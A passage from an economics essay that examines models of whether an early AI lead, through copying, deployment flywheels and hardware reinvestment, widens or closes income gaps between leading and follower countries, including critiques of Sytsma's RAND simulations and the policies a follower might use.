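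$$\dot{F}_B = a + \delta (F - F_B)$$

Here $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. As the gap narrows, less is left to copy. A follower that depends on copying therefore slows down as it approaches a leader that has stopped, much as in Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model of whole economies. If the gap is $G$ when the leader stops, catching up takes

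$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up, because copying supplies 81% of its progress at the start. Gan calculated the 81% from the lag and the catch-up time, which are both judgements by the AI Futures Project rather than measurements. In the simpler version above, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply 94%, and an eight-month lag 58%.

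Gan also finds that if both sides pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, the lead measured in time shrinks even though the gap in capability stays the same. A follower that secretly resumes work after one year needs 8.6 months to reach the leader's level, and one that resumes after two years needs 5.7 months. Kokotajlo's correction applies here too, with growing computing power in place of public ideas. Gan assumes that better AI makes research ten times as productive within 18 months, so the exact times fit something closer to an intelligence explosion than a gradual takeoff. The tendency of copying to fade does not depend on that assumption.

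### Ten years late in poorer countries

Few low-income countries are trying to build the most capable models, so the delay that matters for them is in using AI. Mali's income per head was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, examines what would happen to countries like Mali if AI caused growth to accelerate again.

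In its central scenario, machines take over the remaining human tasks in the leading economies over 15 years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth there rises from 2% to 18% a year. Developing countries go through the same change ten years later. To isolate the cost of the delay, the model compares a developing country with itself, once with the delay and once without. Ordinary growth then cancels out and only the extra growth from AI, $B$, matters. With a delay of $D$ years, the final ratio of incomes is

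$$\frac{y_{\text{no delay}}}{y_{\text{delay}}} = e^{BD} = e^{0.16 \times 10} \approx 4.95$$

After 25 years, average income in the developing world is therefore about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. On the same settings, it would still have risen roughly fivefold from today's $4,200 a head. The shortfall affects 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China and has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion. Each year gained is worth about $42.6 trillion, more than a third of what the world now produces in a year. (Ten times $42.6 trillion falls well short of the total, so the figure must be for the first year cut from the delay. Later cuts would add to larger incomes.)

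In *Catch-up growth after AI*, a technical note on the model, Latham-Proença (2026) derives the delay from the cost of machines. A firm automates a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person. Machines cost more to run where credit is expensive, power is unreliable and engineers are scarce, and they save less where wages are low. In an example from Coefficient Giving, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but loses $48,000 if it replaces one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. If machines cost ten times as much relative to labour in the poorer country, and machine costs halve every three years, automation becomes profitable there ten years later. Latham-Proença notes that raw wages exaggerate the difference, because an accountant in Malawi processes fewer accounts in a year.

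The ten-year estimate also rests on historical data. In Comin and Mestieri's data, poor countries got recent technologies six to eight years late, and the estimate adds a margin for less intensive use. Ten years may be too few. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that history offers few cases of a fixed delay. Much of the world has yet to adopt electricity fully, which means many followers are on a path that never reaches the leader's level. Coefficient Giving accepts that it is probably too optimistic to assume eventual full adoption, which would make the true cost higher.

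The growth rate is more doubtful than the delay. Latham-Proença took the 18% from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and does not present it as a forecast. In that model, the economy invests 56% of its output. With a more familiar investment share of 25%, and depreciation of 5%, every dollar of machinery would have to produce 92 cents of output a year to reach the same growth rate. Growth also depends heavily on how much work machines take over. If they take over three quarters of the remaining tasks, growth rises to 12.1%, and the same ten-year delay leaves output lower by a factor of about 2.7. If they take over half, growth rises to 7.7% and the factor is 1.8. Most mainstream economists expect AI to add tenths of a percentage point to growth, in which case a ten-year delay would lower output by a few per cent.

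Once both paths reach full automation, nothing in the model closes the gap. If AI's boost to growth were temporary, the delayed countries would still be getting it after the leaders had slowed, and would catch up. If growth stayed high, they could catch up only by growing faster than the leaders, as poorer countries have often done.

### Why catch-up growth might end

For about 75 years, the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, attributes this to underused labour. A poor country has many workers and few machines, so importing machines and know-how raises its output quickly. If machines can do all the work, extra workers no longer make a machine more productive, and investors lose their main reason to put machines where labour is cheap.

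When machines do everything, output is proportional to the stock of capital, so $Y = qK$. If a country invests a share $s$ of its output and its capital depreciates at the rate $\delta$, it grows at $sq - \delta$ however much capital it has. Two countries with the same saving rate and technology therefore grow at the same rate, and the richer one stays ahead by the same proportion. As Trammell puts it, countries' incomes per person remain roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with.

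Trammell credits this point to Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, who also show how a poor country could lose ground in absolute terms. In their model, a developing country exports goods made only with labour, and world output is $Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$. Automation raises $\alpha$, the share of income that goes to capital. A small increase changes the income of labour in proportion to

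$$(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{K}{L} - 1$$

The first term is labour's share of the extra output, and the $-1$ is what labour loses to machines. Firms gain from automating once $K/L$ is above 1 in the model's units, but if $\alpha$ is one third, labour gains only when $K/L$ is above about 4.5. Between those values, automation raises world income but makes a country that exports labour poorer, because its export prices fall relative to its import prices. A government can tax the winners at home to compensate the losers, but it has no claim on winners abroad.

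This loss may not last, because higher returns encourage people to build more capital, which can raise wages again. In the version of the model with only capital and labour, workers end up better off as long as the long-run interest rate is unchanged. If land or minerals are scarce, the loss can be permanent. Korinek and Stiglitz also say that AI could help workers without replacing them, as the microscope did. They expect China to be among the winners.

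### What poorer countries could do instead

In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, considered a world in which openly available models stay six to nine months behind the best ones. Everybody would then have AGI within months of its invention. At 18% annual growth, a nine-month delay would mean forgoing only about 14% in growth. Poor countries also sometimes skip a stage of technology. For example, Imas pointed out that mobile banking is much more common in Nigeria than in Germany.

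But a model can arrive years before people use it productively. Coefficient Giving cites Windows device data from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper showing that people in poor countries use language models less. Another IMF paper, *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide* (Imam and Temple, 2026), concludes that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends less on access than on the capacity to use it. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adds that poorer countries have few of the knowledge-intensive services in which AI yields most of its gains. It also lists weak digital infrastructure, low skills and scarce finance among the barriers. The longer delay therefore seems closer to the truth for output, though ten years is still a guess.

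Imported AI services could remove some of those barriers. A chemical plant in Nigeria that cannot find enough chemical engineers might get by with an AI system. Coefficient Giving finds this hopeful but doubts that it outweighs the high cost of machinery and credit. A country also has to earn the money to pay for heavy use of AI, and Ethiopia's garment industry will not earn it if robots make clothes cheaply in rich countries. Minerals, energy and tourism are better prospects. People in poor countries would benefit from cheap medicines and electric cars even if their countries did not catch up, provided they had some income to buy them.

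Local resources will help a few countries a great deal. Trammell notes that American companies are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil. But natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, so the poorest countries would receive only a small share of that income from resources even if they owned all of them. Foreigners already own much of the natural resources in these countries, including about half of South Africa's. The 5% share could rise. In the extreme case that Korinek and Stiglitz consider, where machines replace workers completely, resource owners eventually receive all the gains from rising productivity. Trammell expects the share to rise if robot factories and solar panels ever fill the world, but thinks that is probably a long way off.

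A country can also buy part of the AI economy. In the interview with Patel, Trammell advised developing countries to start investing now, through sovereign wealth funds or by subsidising citizens' share purchases, because high returns would turn small savings into large incomes. Patel doubted that Nigeria owns much of Anthropic or of the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix, and worried that much of the gain would go to privately held companies. Trammell replied that such companies still make up well under 20% of the value of sizeable American companies. A more basic problem is that the poorest countries have the least to invest, and Trammell himself argues that what they own at the start determines where they end up.

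Trammell's argument and Coefficient Giving's central scenario both require machines that can do physical work. If AI takes over office work but robots remain clumsy or expensive, poor countries could specialise in making physical goods for export, helped by their young workforces. Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point would then matter much less.

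## How can use and reinvestment turn a temporary lead into a lasting one?

A follower that starts a fixed time later, or with less capital, is poorer than the leader by a constant proportion once growth is steady. This proportional gap can keep growing only if being ahead makes the leader improve faster. Sytsma's model, which RAND published in February 2026, includes two ways this can happen without an intelligence explosion. In a deployment flywheel, wide use of AI improves it, which leads firms to use it more widely. In a hardware-reinvestment loop, AI income pays for chips and data centres, which allow more deployment, better AI and more income.

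To examine when these loops are stronger than diffusion, Sytsma imagines two blocs that make the same single good, in a world where AI can fully replace human labour. The leader has a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary lead in AI capability, deployment or hardware that lasts between three months and two years. Once it ends, only the loops and diffusion determine whether the gap closes or widens.

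### Five gaps, measured in logarithms

The model includes only the gaps between the leader and the follower, measured as differences in natural logarithms. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.1 means the leader is about 10% ahead, 0.69 means it has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a leader whose labour is twice as productive and three times as plentiful has a labour gap of ln 2 + ln 3, or ln 6.

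In what follows, each letter stands for the gap itself. (Several of the letters had other meanings in earlier formulas.)

| Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|
| $x$ | Technology quality: how much a unit of labour, human or AI, produces |
| $z$ | Deployment: how much labour, human and AI together, there is per person |
| $h$ | Hardware: the chips, data centres and power available to run AI |
| $k$ | Capital: all other machines and buildings, per person |
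| $y$ | Income per person |

Suppose the follower has one AI worker for every person, each as productive as a human. It has twice the labour it would have without AI. If the leader has nine AI workers for every person, it has ten times the labour. The deployment gap is then ln 5, or about 1.6. Income depends on the other gaps through

$$y = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)(x + z)$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3.

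### How the gaps change

Three equations give the yearly change in each of the AI gaps, marked with a dot:

$$\dot{x} = \phi + \lambda_x x + \beta \min(z, h)$$

$$\dot{z} = \xi + \rho x + \lambda_z z - \tau \max(z - h, 0)$$

$$\dot{h} = \psi + \mu y + \lambda_h h$$

The terms $\phi$, $\xi$ and $\psi$ represent the head start. If $\phi$ is 0.5, the leader's technology pulls about 65% ahead in a year for reasons outside the model, such as better laboratories. All three terms fall towards zero once the head start ends.

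The three $\lambda$ terms represent diffusion, and each shrinks its gap when it is negative. With $\lambda_x$ at −0.14, half of a technology gap disappears in five years if nothing sustains it, because the follower copies and does its own research. The term $\lambda_z$ covers licensing and the imitation of successful uses, and $\lambda_h$ covers the follower building its own chip factories and data centres. Here $\lambda_x$ is negative throughout. A positive value would mean that better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to widen the gap unaided, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

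The loops come from three other parameters. Learning from use, $\beta$, is the rate at which running AI at scale yields data and experience that improve it. Firms can't learn from AI they lack the chips to run, so the equation uses the smaller of the deployment gap and the hardware gap. The parameter $\rho$ measures how far better AI leads to wider use, since firms hand more work to a system that is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. The third, $\mu$, measures how strongly higher income leads to more hardware. Sytsma ties $\mu$ to spending on AI infrastructure, and the highest value he simulates, 0.1, corresponds to 10% of total output a year, a wartime level of effort. He had no similar basis for choosing $\beta$ and $\rho$, whose effects he calls "entirely without empirical precedent".

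Finally, $\tau$ slows deployment when hardware runs short. The test for a shortage is odd because it uses only the gaps between the blocs, not how many chips each has. The leader would hit the limit as soon as its lead in deployment exceeded its lead in hardware, even if both blocs had chips to spare.

### Four cases

Hardware is slack when firms can deploy as much AI as they want, and binding when chips or power set the limit. Capital, for its part, can adjust fast or slowly. If it adjusts fast, investors quickly supply the buildings and machines that a more productive economy can use. The capital gap then equals $x + z$, and so does the income gap. If it adjusts slowly, each bloc builds its capital out of its own savings, and the capital gap follows the income gap at the rate at which capital wears out:

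$$\dot{k} = \delta (y - k)$$

A new lead in technology or deployment at first produces only 70% of the income gap it would produce with fast capital. The rest arrives over years, as the leader adds capital. The combinations give four cases, each with a condition for the gap to widen when technology diffuses:

| | Slack hardware | Binding hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | $\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$ | $\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$ |
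| Slow capital | The same, but income lags behind | The same, but the gap grows more slowly |

### The deployment flywheel

Suppose hardware is slack and the head start is over. The technology gap grows if learning from use adds more than diffusion removes, so $\beta z$ must exceed $|\lambda_x| x$. The deployment gap grows if $\rho x$ exceeds $|\lambda_z| z$. Multiplying the two inequalities cancels $x$ and $z$ and leaves

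$$\beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

where the right-hand side is positive because both $\lambda$ terms are negative. The left-hand side is the strength of one full turn of the flywheel, from use to better AI and back to use. If it is smaller than the right-hand side, the two gaps cannot both keep growing, whatever their proportions, and the lead fades.

Sytsma built an example in which all three leads fade quickly but the flywheel is very strong. Each $\lambda$ is −0.2, so a gap left to itself halves in three and a half years, while $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9 and $\mu$ is 0.1. The flywheel's strength is then 0.81 against a threshold of 0.04. If the technology and deployment gaps are equal, each loses 0.2 of its size a year to diffusion and gains 0.9 from the other, so both grow at about 0.70 a year and double roughly every twelve months. (This growth rate and the ones below are calculations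 from Sytsma's parameters and do not appear in his study.)

The flywheel cannot run like this for long, because on this path the hardware gap settles at only 22% of the deployment gap and hardware becomes the limiting factor. The hardware gap would keep pace only if $\mu$ were at least 0.45, more than four times the wartime value. In Sytsma's own example, the head start is equal in technology, deployment and hardware, and hardware becomes the limiting factor almost immediately. He concludes that a flywheel may start a leader pulling away, but that reinvestment in hardware sustains it.

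### The hardware-reinvestment loop

A shortage of chips slows the leader by stopping it from using its better AI as widely as it would like. But the shortage may not help the follower, because whoever has the larger income can buy more of whatever is scarce.

When hardware binds, the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap, and with fast capital the income gap is $x + h$. The technology gap now grows if $\beta h$ exceeds $|\lambda_x| x$. The hardware gap grows if reinvestment, $\mu(x + h)$, exceeds what diffusion removes, $|\lambda_h| h$. Rearranged, the requirement for hardware is that $\mu x$ exceeds $(|\lambda_h| - \mu) h$. Multiplying as before gives

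$$\beta\mu > \lambda_x(\lambda_h + \mu)$$

The term $\lambda_h + \mu$ is the rate at which a hardware lead would fade by itself, net of the hardware bought with the extra income the lead earns.

In the flywheel example, the left-hand side is 0.09 and the right-hand side is 0.02, so the gap still widens. The technology gap settles at about two and a half times the hardware gap, and both grow at about 0.15 a year. The shortage cuts their growth rate by almost four fifths, so they double about every four and a half years instead of every year.

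Fast copying might not stop the gap from growing either. With the other values unchanged, $\lambda_x$ would have to reach −0.9, meaning that copying would halve an unsupported technology gap about every nine months. In his article for RAND's Substack on the geopolitics of AGI, Sytsma likewise argues, without the algebra, that the loop can sustain itself even when technology diffuses fairly freely, because the richer side builds infrastructure faster than its rival can respond.

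He contrasts this with an example called the stable gap, in which each $\lambda$ is −0.15, $\beta$ is 0.2, $\rho$ is 0.4 and $\mu$ is 0.05. With slack hardware, this gap would also widen, at about 0.13 a year, because $\beta\rho$ is 0.08 and the threshold is 0.0225. With binding hardware, $\beta\mu$ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.015, so the gap closes, but only at about 2% a year, a half-life of 32 years. By coincidence, that is close to the rate at which Barro and Sala-i-Martin found American states converging.

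Both examples start with the same head start, worth 0.5 a year in each AI gap for six months. If it then ends abruptly, hardware binds and capital adjusts fast, the equations give the leader these multiples of the follower's income:

| Years after the head start | Flywheel example | Stable gap example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 25 | 1.5 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3 million | 1.4 |

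The examples are hard to tell apart at the start and differ mostly in $\beta$, which nobody has measured well. In the stable gap example, raising $\beta$ from 0.2 to just above 0.3 would make the gap widen. We need evidence on the industry to tell whether AI companies learn that much from use, and whether they turn the income into a growing lead in hardware.

The condition also depends heavily on $\lambda_h$, which sets how fast the follower's hardware catches up. Sytsma based it on how long data centres and chip factories take to build (two and a half to six and a half years for a factory). In his equation, the follower's hardware catches up by a fixed fraction of the gap each year, however poor the follower has become. This favours the follower, because building hardware takes money as well as time. For ordinary capital he uses a simple accounting rule, in which the gap in capital moves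 towards the gap in income. If hardware followed the same rule, $\mu$ and $-\lambda_h$ would be equal, the right-hand side of the condition would be zero, and any learning from use would be enough to widen the gap.

### Why slow capital only delays the outcome

When hardware is slack, the equations for technology and deployment don't depend on capital. The gaps in technology and deployment therefore reinforce each other at the same speed whether investors are quick or slow, and capital only affects how much income the leader gets from its advantage. In the flywheel example, with 10% annual depreciation, slow capital makes the income gap about 27% smaller at any moment. Since the gap doubles every year, it reaches any given size only about five months later.

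Slow capital has a larger effect when hardware binds, because the lower income also leaves less money for chips. In the flywheel example, the growth rate falls from 0.15 to about 0.11 a year, and the doubling time rises from four and a half years to six. Sytsma calls this the most complicated of the four combinations and says it has no simple interpretation. Still, he derives the same threshold in his appendix as with fast capital, because a delay in building the leader's factories and offices does not strengthen diffusion. The delay does give the follower more time to catch up technologically before the full income gap appears.

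### A gap in growth rates that also widens

The three-million-fold lead in the table is far larger than constant growth rates would produce. If one bloc grew 10 percentage points faster than the other, the logarithm of their income ratio would rise by the same amount every year. In the unstable version of this model, that logarithm grows exponentially, so the difference in growth rates widens too. By year 20 of the flywheel example, the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's is growing about tenfold a year.

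This means the ratio between the blocs grows superexponentially, even though the scenario was chosen to exclude an intelligence explosion. The model doesn't limit how fast anyone can pour concrete or mine copper, and its equations are linear approximations meant to hold near a reference point. It is a reasonable guide to whether a small gap starts to widen, but I would put little weight on its numbers for gaps of a thousandfold or more.

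Sytsma concedes in a footnote that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, fewer starting conditions would lead to divergence, and a gap that would otherwise grow without limit would settle at a very large but finite size. In the flywheel example, the gap would stop growing once catch-up in technology had strengthened from 0.2 to 0.9 a year. Its size by then depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens as the gap widens. If $\lambda_x$ became more negative by 0.5 for each unit of the technology gap, the leader would end up about 16 times as rich as the follower. At 0.1 per unit, it would end up more than a million times as rich, which is in practice no different from a gap that grows without limit.

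The evidence on countries suggests that catch-up may not strengthen that way. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared two formulas for how much a follower gains from a leader's technology each year. If $A_L$ and $A_F$ are the two productivity levels and $c$ is the follower's capacity to absorb technology, the formulas are

$$c\left(\frac{A_L}{A_F} - 1\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad c\left(1 - \frac{A_F}{A_L}\right)$$

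Under the formula on the left, catch-up is nine times as strong when the leader is ten times as productive as the follower as when it is twice as productive. The follower always ends up growing as fast as the leader, with a finite gap between them. Under the formula on the right, catch-up is only 1.8 times as strong and can never exceed $c$, perhaps because very advanced technology is hard to use in a very different economy. If the leader's own research gives it a growth advantage larger than $c$, the follower keeps falling further behind. Under Sytsma's linear rule, catch-up is 3.3 times as strong.

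Data for 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 fit the formula on the right better. Benhabib and Spiegel assumed that a country's capacity to absorb technology depends on education, and estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. They found 27 countries below that level, and 22 of them fell further behind in productivity over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen slightly, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

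If AI followed the same pattern, a small lead could close while a large one with the same feedback loops kept growing. The size of the head start would then matter more than it does in Sytsma's equations, where it affects how soon a gap becomes large but not whether it widens. However, the comparison fits the great powers only loosely, since China and Europe have no shortage of schooling.

Other parameters could also change over time. Sytsma suggests that $\beta$ might rise as AI systems become more sophisticated and produce more valuable data, and that new hardware bottlenecks could appear as old ones ease. Breakthroughs could also come in jumps, which smooth equations cannot represent.

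### If people remain necessary

Sytsma assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for labour. This removes the usual constraint on deployment, because a second AI worker adds as much as the first and no task has to wait for a person. Sytsma chose the assumption as a limiting case that matches common definitions of AGI, and admits that it overstates what AI can do today.

His appendix relaxes it. The ease of substitution between human and AI labour becomes a number, $\sigma$, which is infinite for perfect substitutes, and effective labour per person becomes

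$$\left(1 + (\eta a)^{\epsilon}\right)^{1/\epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $a$ is AI labour per person and $\eta$ is its productivity relative to a human's. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises effective labour by less than 1%, and the loops that work through deployment weaken by a similar factor. With $\sigma$ at 2 and equal amounts of human and AI labour, the increase is 0.5%. With a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, it is 0.91%. The weakening therefore mostly disappears as AI spreads, and Sytsma concludes that imperfect substitution changes the timing of a decisive economic advantage more than its possibility.

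This is reassuring only if $\sigma$ is above 1, so that human and AI labour are gross substitutes, inputs for which having much more of one raises its share of income. Below 1, the same formula gives the opposite result. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and there is a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, adding 1% more AI labour raises effective labour by only about 0.01%. Starting from equal amounts of each, even unlimited AI labour could at most double effective labour. A leader would gain less and less from deploying more AI, and both loops would fade however strong they were at first.

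Economists who study bottlenecks take the possibility seriously. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation causes explosive growth only once every weak link in production is gone. It proposes that checking AI's work will be the last such link, so that the 1% of work that needs human oversight holds back the other 99%. It also cites a contrasting model by Pascual Restrepo, in which AI eventually takes over every task essential to growth. People then keep only inessential work, and labour's share of income approaches zero, although total wages do not fall below their level before AGI. Sytsma's loops would run freely under Restrepo's assumptions, but a lasting weak link would at least make them much slower, and the follower could use the time to catch up.

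### Trade between the blocs

The two blocs in the model also don't trade with each other. Trade could matter a great deal, as Acemoglu and Ventura showed in *The World Income Distribution* (2002), using a model that otherwise strongly favours divergence. In their model, capital never has diminishing returns within a country and technology never spreads, so without trade, countries that save more would grow faster forever.

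With trade, countries all end up growing at the same rate. Each country specialises in different goods, so one that builds capital faster than others has more of its own goods to sell, and their prices fall. Its capital then earns less, which discourages further investment. Other countries sell more to it at better prices, which encourages investment there. Countries that save more are still richer, but by a constant proportion. In the data, holding technology and other influences constant, each extra percentage point of growth was associated with a fall of about 0.6 points in the price of a country's exports relative to its imports.

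Falling export prices might not restrain the leader in the case that concerns Sytsma. The effect depends on each side making goods that the other cannot easily replace, and Acemoglu and Ventura note that it disappears if foreign and domestic goods are perfect substitutes. A bloc with AGI and enough robots could make most of what it now imports. Growth in Acemoglu and Ventura's model also comes from building up capital, whereas Sytsma's leader improves its technology by using what it has built. And governments that see each other as rivals may not allow much trade. Falling export prices would probably weaken the reinvestment loop by reducing the income available for hardware, but they might not stop it.

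A recent model that includes trade and assumes much more ordinary AI supports the same conclusion. In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) project that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head over the next decade, depending on the country. Countries that adopt little AI benefit from cheaper imports, which can supply up to half of their gains, according to the team's shorter account, *Global trade linkages and the cross-country distribution of the gains from AI*. But if a typical rich country adopted no AI while everyone else did, it would gain only about 0.03 points a year, because its firms would lose customers to cheaper foreign rivals. Learning from trading partners helps more. When the model assumes a deliberately strong version of this effect, Mexico's gains roughly triple, but the ranking of countries barely changes.

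Open borders can even widen a gap. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, Alonso, Berg and colleagues (2020) model a rich and a poor country where robots replace workers. The rich country starts with more robots and more of the capital that complements them, so investors move money there from the poor country, whose output falls for a time. If the robots replace only unskilled workers, the poor country may also suffer a lasting fall in its export prices, much as in Korinek and Stiglitz's model. In *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) find a similar pressure on emerging economies, which adopt AI later and face a rising cost of capital in the meantime. The divergence in their model is temporary but can last a long time.

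## How often does that model end in dominance, and could the follower prevent it?

Nobody knows the right parameter values, so Sytsma solved these equations 4,000 times with different ones. The runs cover eight settings (four lengths of head start, each with fast or slow capital), and the published percentages imply 500 runs per setting. For each run, he drew every uncertain parameter independently from a range in which all values were equally likely, then tracked the gaps between leader and follower over 20 simulated years.

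He counted a run as extreme if the leader's income per person grew to 100 times the follower's. To get there from parity in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. At that point, a leader that put a tenth of its output into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output on it every year. The exact cutoff hardly matters, since lowering it to 50 times would add only about one percentage point to the share of extreme runs.

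These are the shares of runs that reached a hundredfold gap:

| Head start | Fast capital | Slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In each setting, another 20% to 24% of runs converged. Sytsma counts a run as convergent if its gap will eventually close, even if the follower is still well behind in year 20. In the remaining runs, the gap was widening but had not reached a hundredfold.

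The threshold was reached in 2,024 runs. In 1,942 of them (96%), $\lambda_x$ was positive, which in this model means an intelligence explosion. The hardware-reinvestment loop drove 80 of the others, and the deployment flywheel drove only 2. He classified each run by the loop that was driving it when it crossed the threshold, so a run that began with the flywheel and then ran short of chips counts under hardware.

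In Sytsma's article on the results, the median time to a hundredfold gap is about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, though a few runs with an explosion took only three years. The 14.5-year figure is probably too low as a typical time, because the simulation ended before a run that needed 25 years could reach the threshold.

### Runs without an explosion

If there is no intelligence explosion, the 1,942 runs are irrelevant. Sytsma doesn't publish how often the runs without one end in dominance, but we can estimate it from his ranges. He drew $\lambda_x$ from between −0.30 and 0.50, so it should be negative in 0.30/0.80 of the runs, or about 1,500. The 82 explosion-free runs that reached the threshold are about 5.5% of those.

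The other outcomes follow in the same way. All 844 convergent runs must be free of an explosion, because a positive $\lambda_x$ makes the gap widen whatever the other parameters are. This gives the following split, inferred from the published ranges and totals:

| Outcome | No explosion (about 1,500 runs) | Explosion (about 2,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap eventually closes | 56% | 0% |
| Gap widens but stays below a hundredfold | 38% | 22% |
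| Gap reaches a hundredfold | 5.5% | 78% |

The number of explosion-free runs could by chance have been about 60 higher or lower than 1,500, but this would change the 5.5% by only about 0.2 percentage points. The 56% is also consistent with the condition for the hardware-reinvestment loop. With values drawn from Sytsma's ranges and $\lambda_x$ negative, that loop is too weak to widen the gap in a little over half of draws.

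In most of the runs in the middle row, the gap seems to have widened only mildly. Sytsma reports that where the gap widened without reaching the threshold, the leader was on average about 1.3 times as rich as the follower by year 20. This looks low for a group that could include ninetyfold gaps. If 1.3 is instead the average natural logarithm of the ratio, the leader was typically about 3.7 times as rich, still far from a hundredfold.

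Convergence can also be very slow. If hardware is the binding constraint and every parameter is in the middle of its explosion-free range, the gap closes in the long run at about half a percent a year, so halving it takes well over a century. Without an explosion, the model often produces a lead that lasts for decades but does not become overwhelming.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

Running a model across many assumptions can show which assumptions matter. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) warned that people often confuse this with prediction. The share of runs that end in dominance would be a probability only if the parameter ranges and the equal weighting reflected real knowledge, and for the most important parameters they don't.

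Sytsma drew $\beta$, for learning from use, and $\rho$, for the effect of better AI on deployment, from between 0 and 1 because he had no evidence to narrow the range. Even the midpoint is a strong assumption. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a leader that deploys twice as much AI as its rival pulls ahead in technology by a further 40% a year from learning alone, before any copying. Capping $\beta$ at 0.5 would raise the share of explosion-free runs with binding hardware that converge from a little over half to about 70%.

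The share of runs with an explosion depends on the upper limit for $\lambda_x$, which Sytsma derived from rough estimates. AI software has recently doubled in effectiveness about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He supposed that automated research would make the leader's progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would count towards technology quality, and that a quarter of the advantage would survive copying:

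$$0.25 \times 0.5 \times (4-1) \times 1.4 \approx 0.53$$

The half has some support in data on past progress, but the quarter is a simplifying assumption. If only a tenth survived copying, the upper limit would be about 0.2. The share of all runs reaching a hundredfold gap would then fall from 51% to at most about 35%, assuming weaker explosions reach it no more often than stronger ones.

The formula also seems to calculate the wrong thing. It gives the amount by which the leader's technology would pull ahead each year, whereas $\lambda_x$ is the rate at which a gap grows in proportion to its size. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. A constant advantage of 0.53 a year would fit better in $\phi$, the head-start term, where it would add the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year. Using it as $\lambda_x$ makes the yearly addition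 grow with the gap, so extreme outcomes become much more common.

Some of the head starts are also large. With average values, fast capital and a 24-month head start, the leader would be about seven times as rich as the follower, before diffusion or any feedback. So the bottom row of the first table does not show what happens to a modest lead.

Sytsma checked the robustness of his results. Changing capital's share of income from 0.3 to 0.1 moves the share of runs that end in a decisive advantage by less than one percentage point, and a much wider range for depreciation makes no material difference. But economists already know those two quantities fairly well. He also varied the parameters of his illustrative examples by 20% and nearly always got the same type of outcome. This suggests the examples are robust, but it does not test the parameter ranges.

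AI's ability to replace workers strengthens the leader's advantage in Sytsma's model, but in another model it may help the follower. In Sytsma's model, the feedback loops that work through deployment favour the leader. They are weaker while people remain important to production and reach full strength once AI can replace them. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China as economies made up of many interacting agents. The United States keeps a stable lead as long as AI assists workers. Once AI produces things independently, growth depends more on how many AI agents a country has and how capable they are, and China has considerable potential to catch up.

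### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tested two policies a follower might use. He took the runs that reach a hundredfold gap and continued each from the moment the leader first became five times as rich, with some parameters changed in the follower's favour until year 20.

"Full-stack denial" means restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and its ability to build more infrastructure. At medium strength, it reduces learning from use and reinvestment in hardware by 20% each and tightens the hardware limit by 40%. It also lowers $\lambda_x$ by 0.04 and $\lambda_h$ by 0.02, so leads in technology and hardware fade faster.

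"Ecosystem containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through technical standards, purchasing rules and restrictions on suppliers. At medium strength, it reduces learning from use by 10% and the effect of better AI on deployment by 20%, and it lowers $\lambda_z$ by 0.02. For both policies, the changes are half as large in the weak version and 1.5 times as large in the strong version.

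The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold until year 20:

| Policy | Strength | No explosion | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| | Medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| | Strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| | Medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| | Strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

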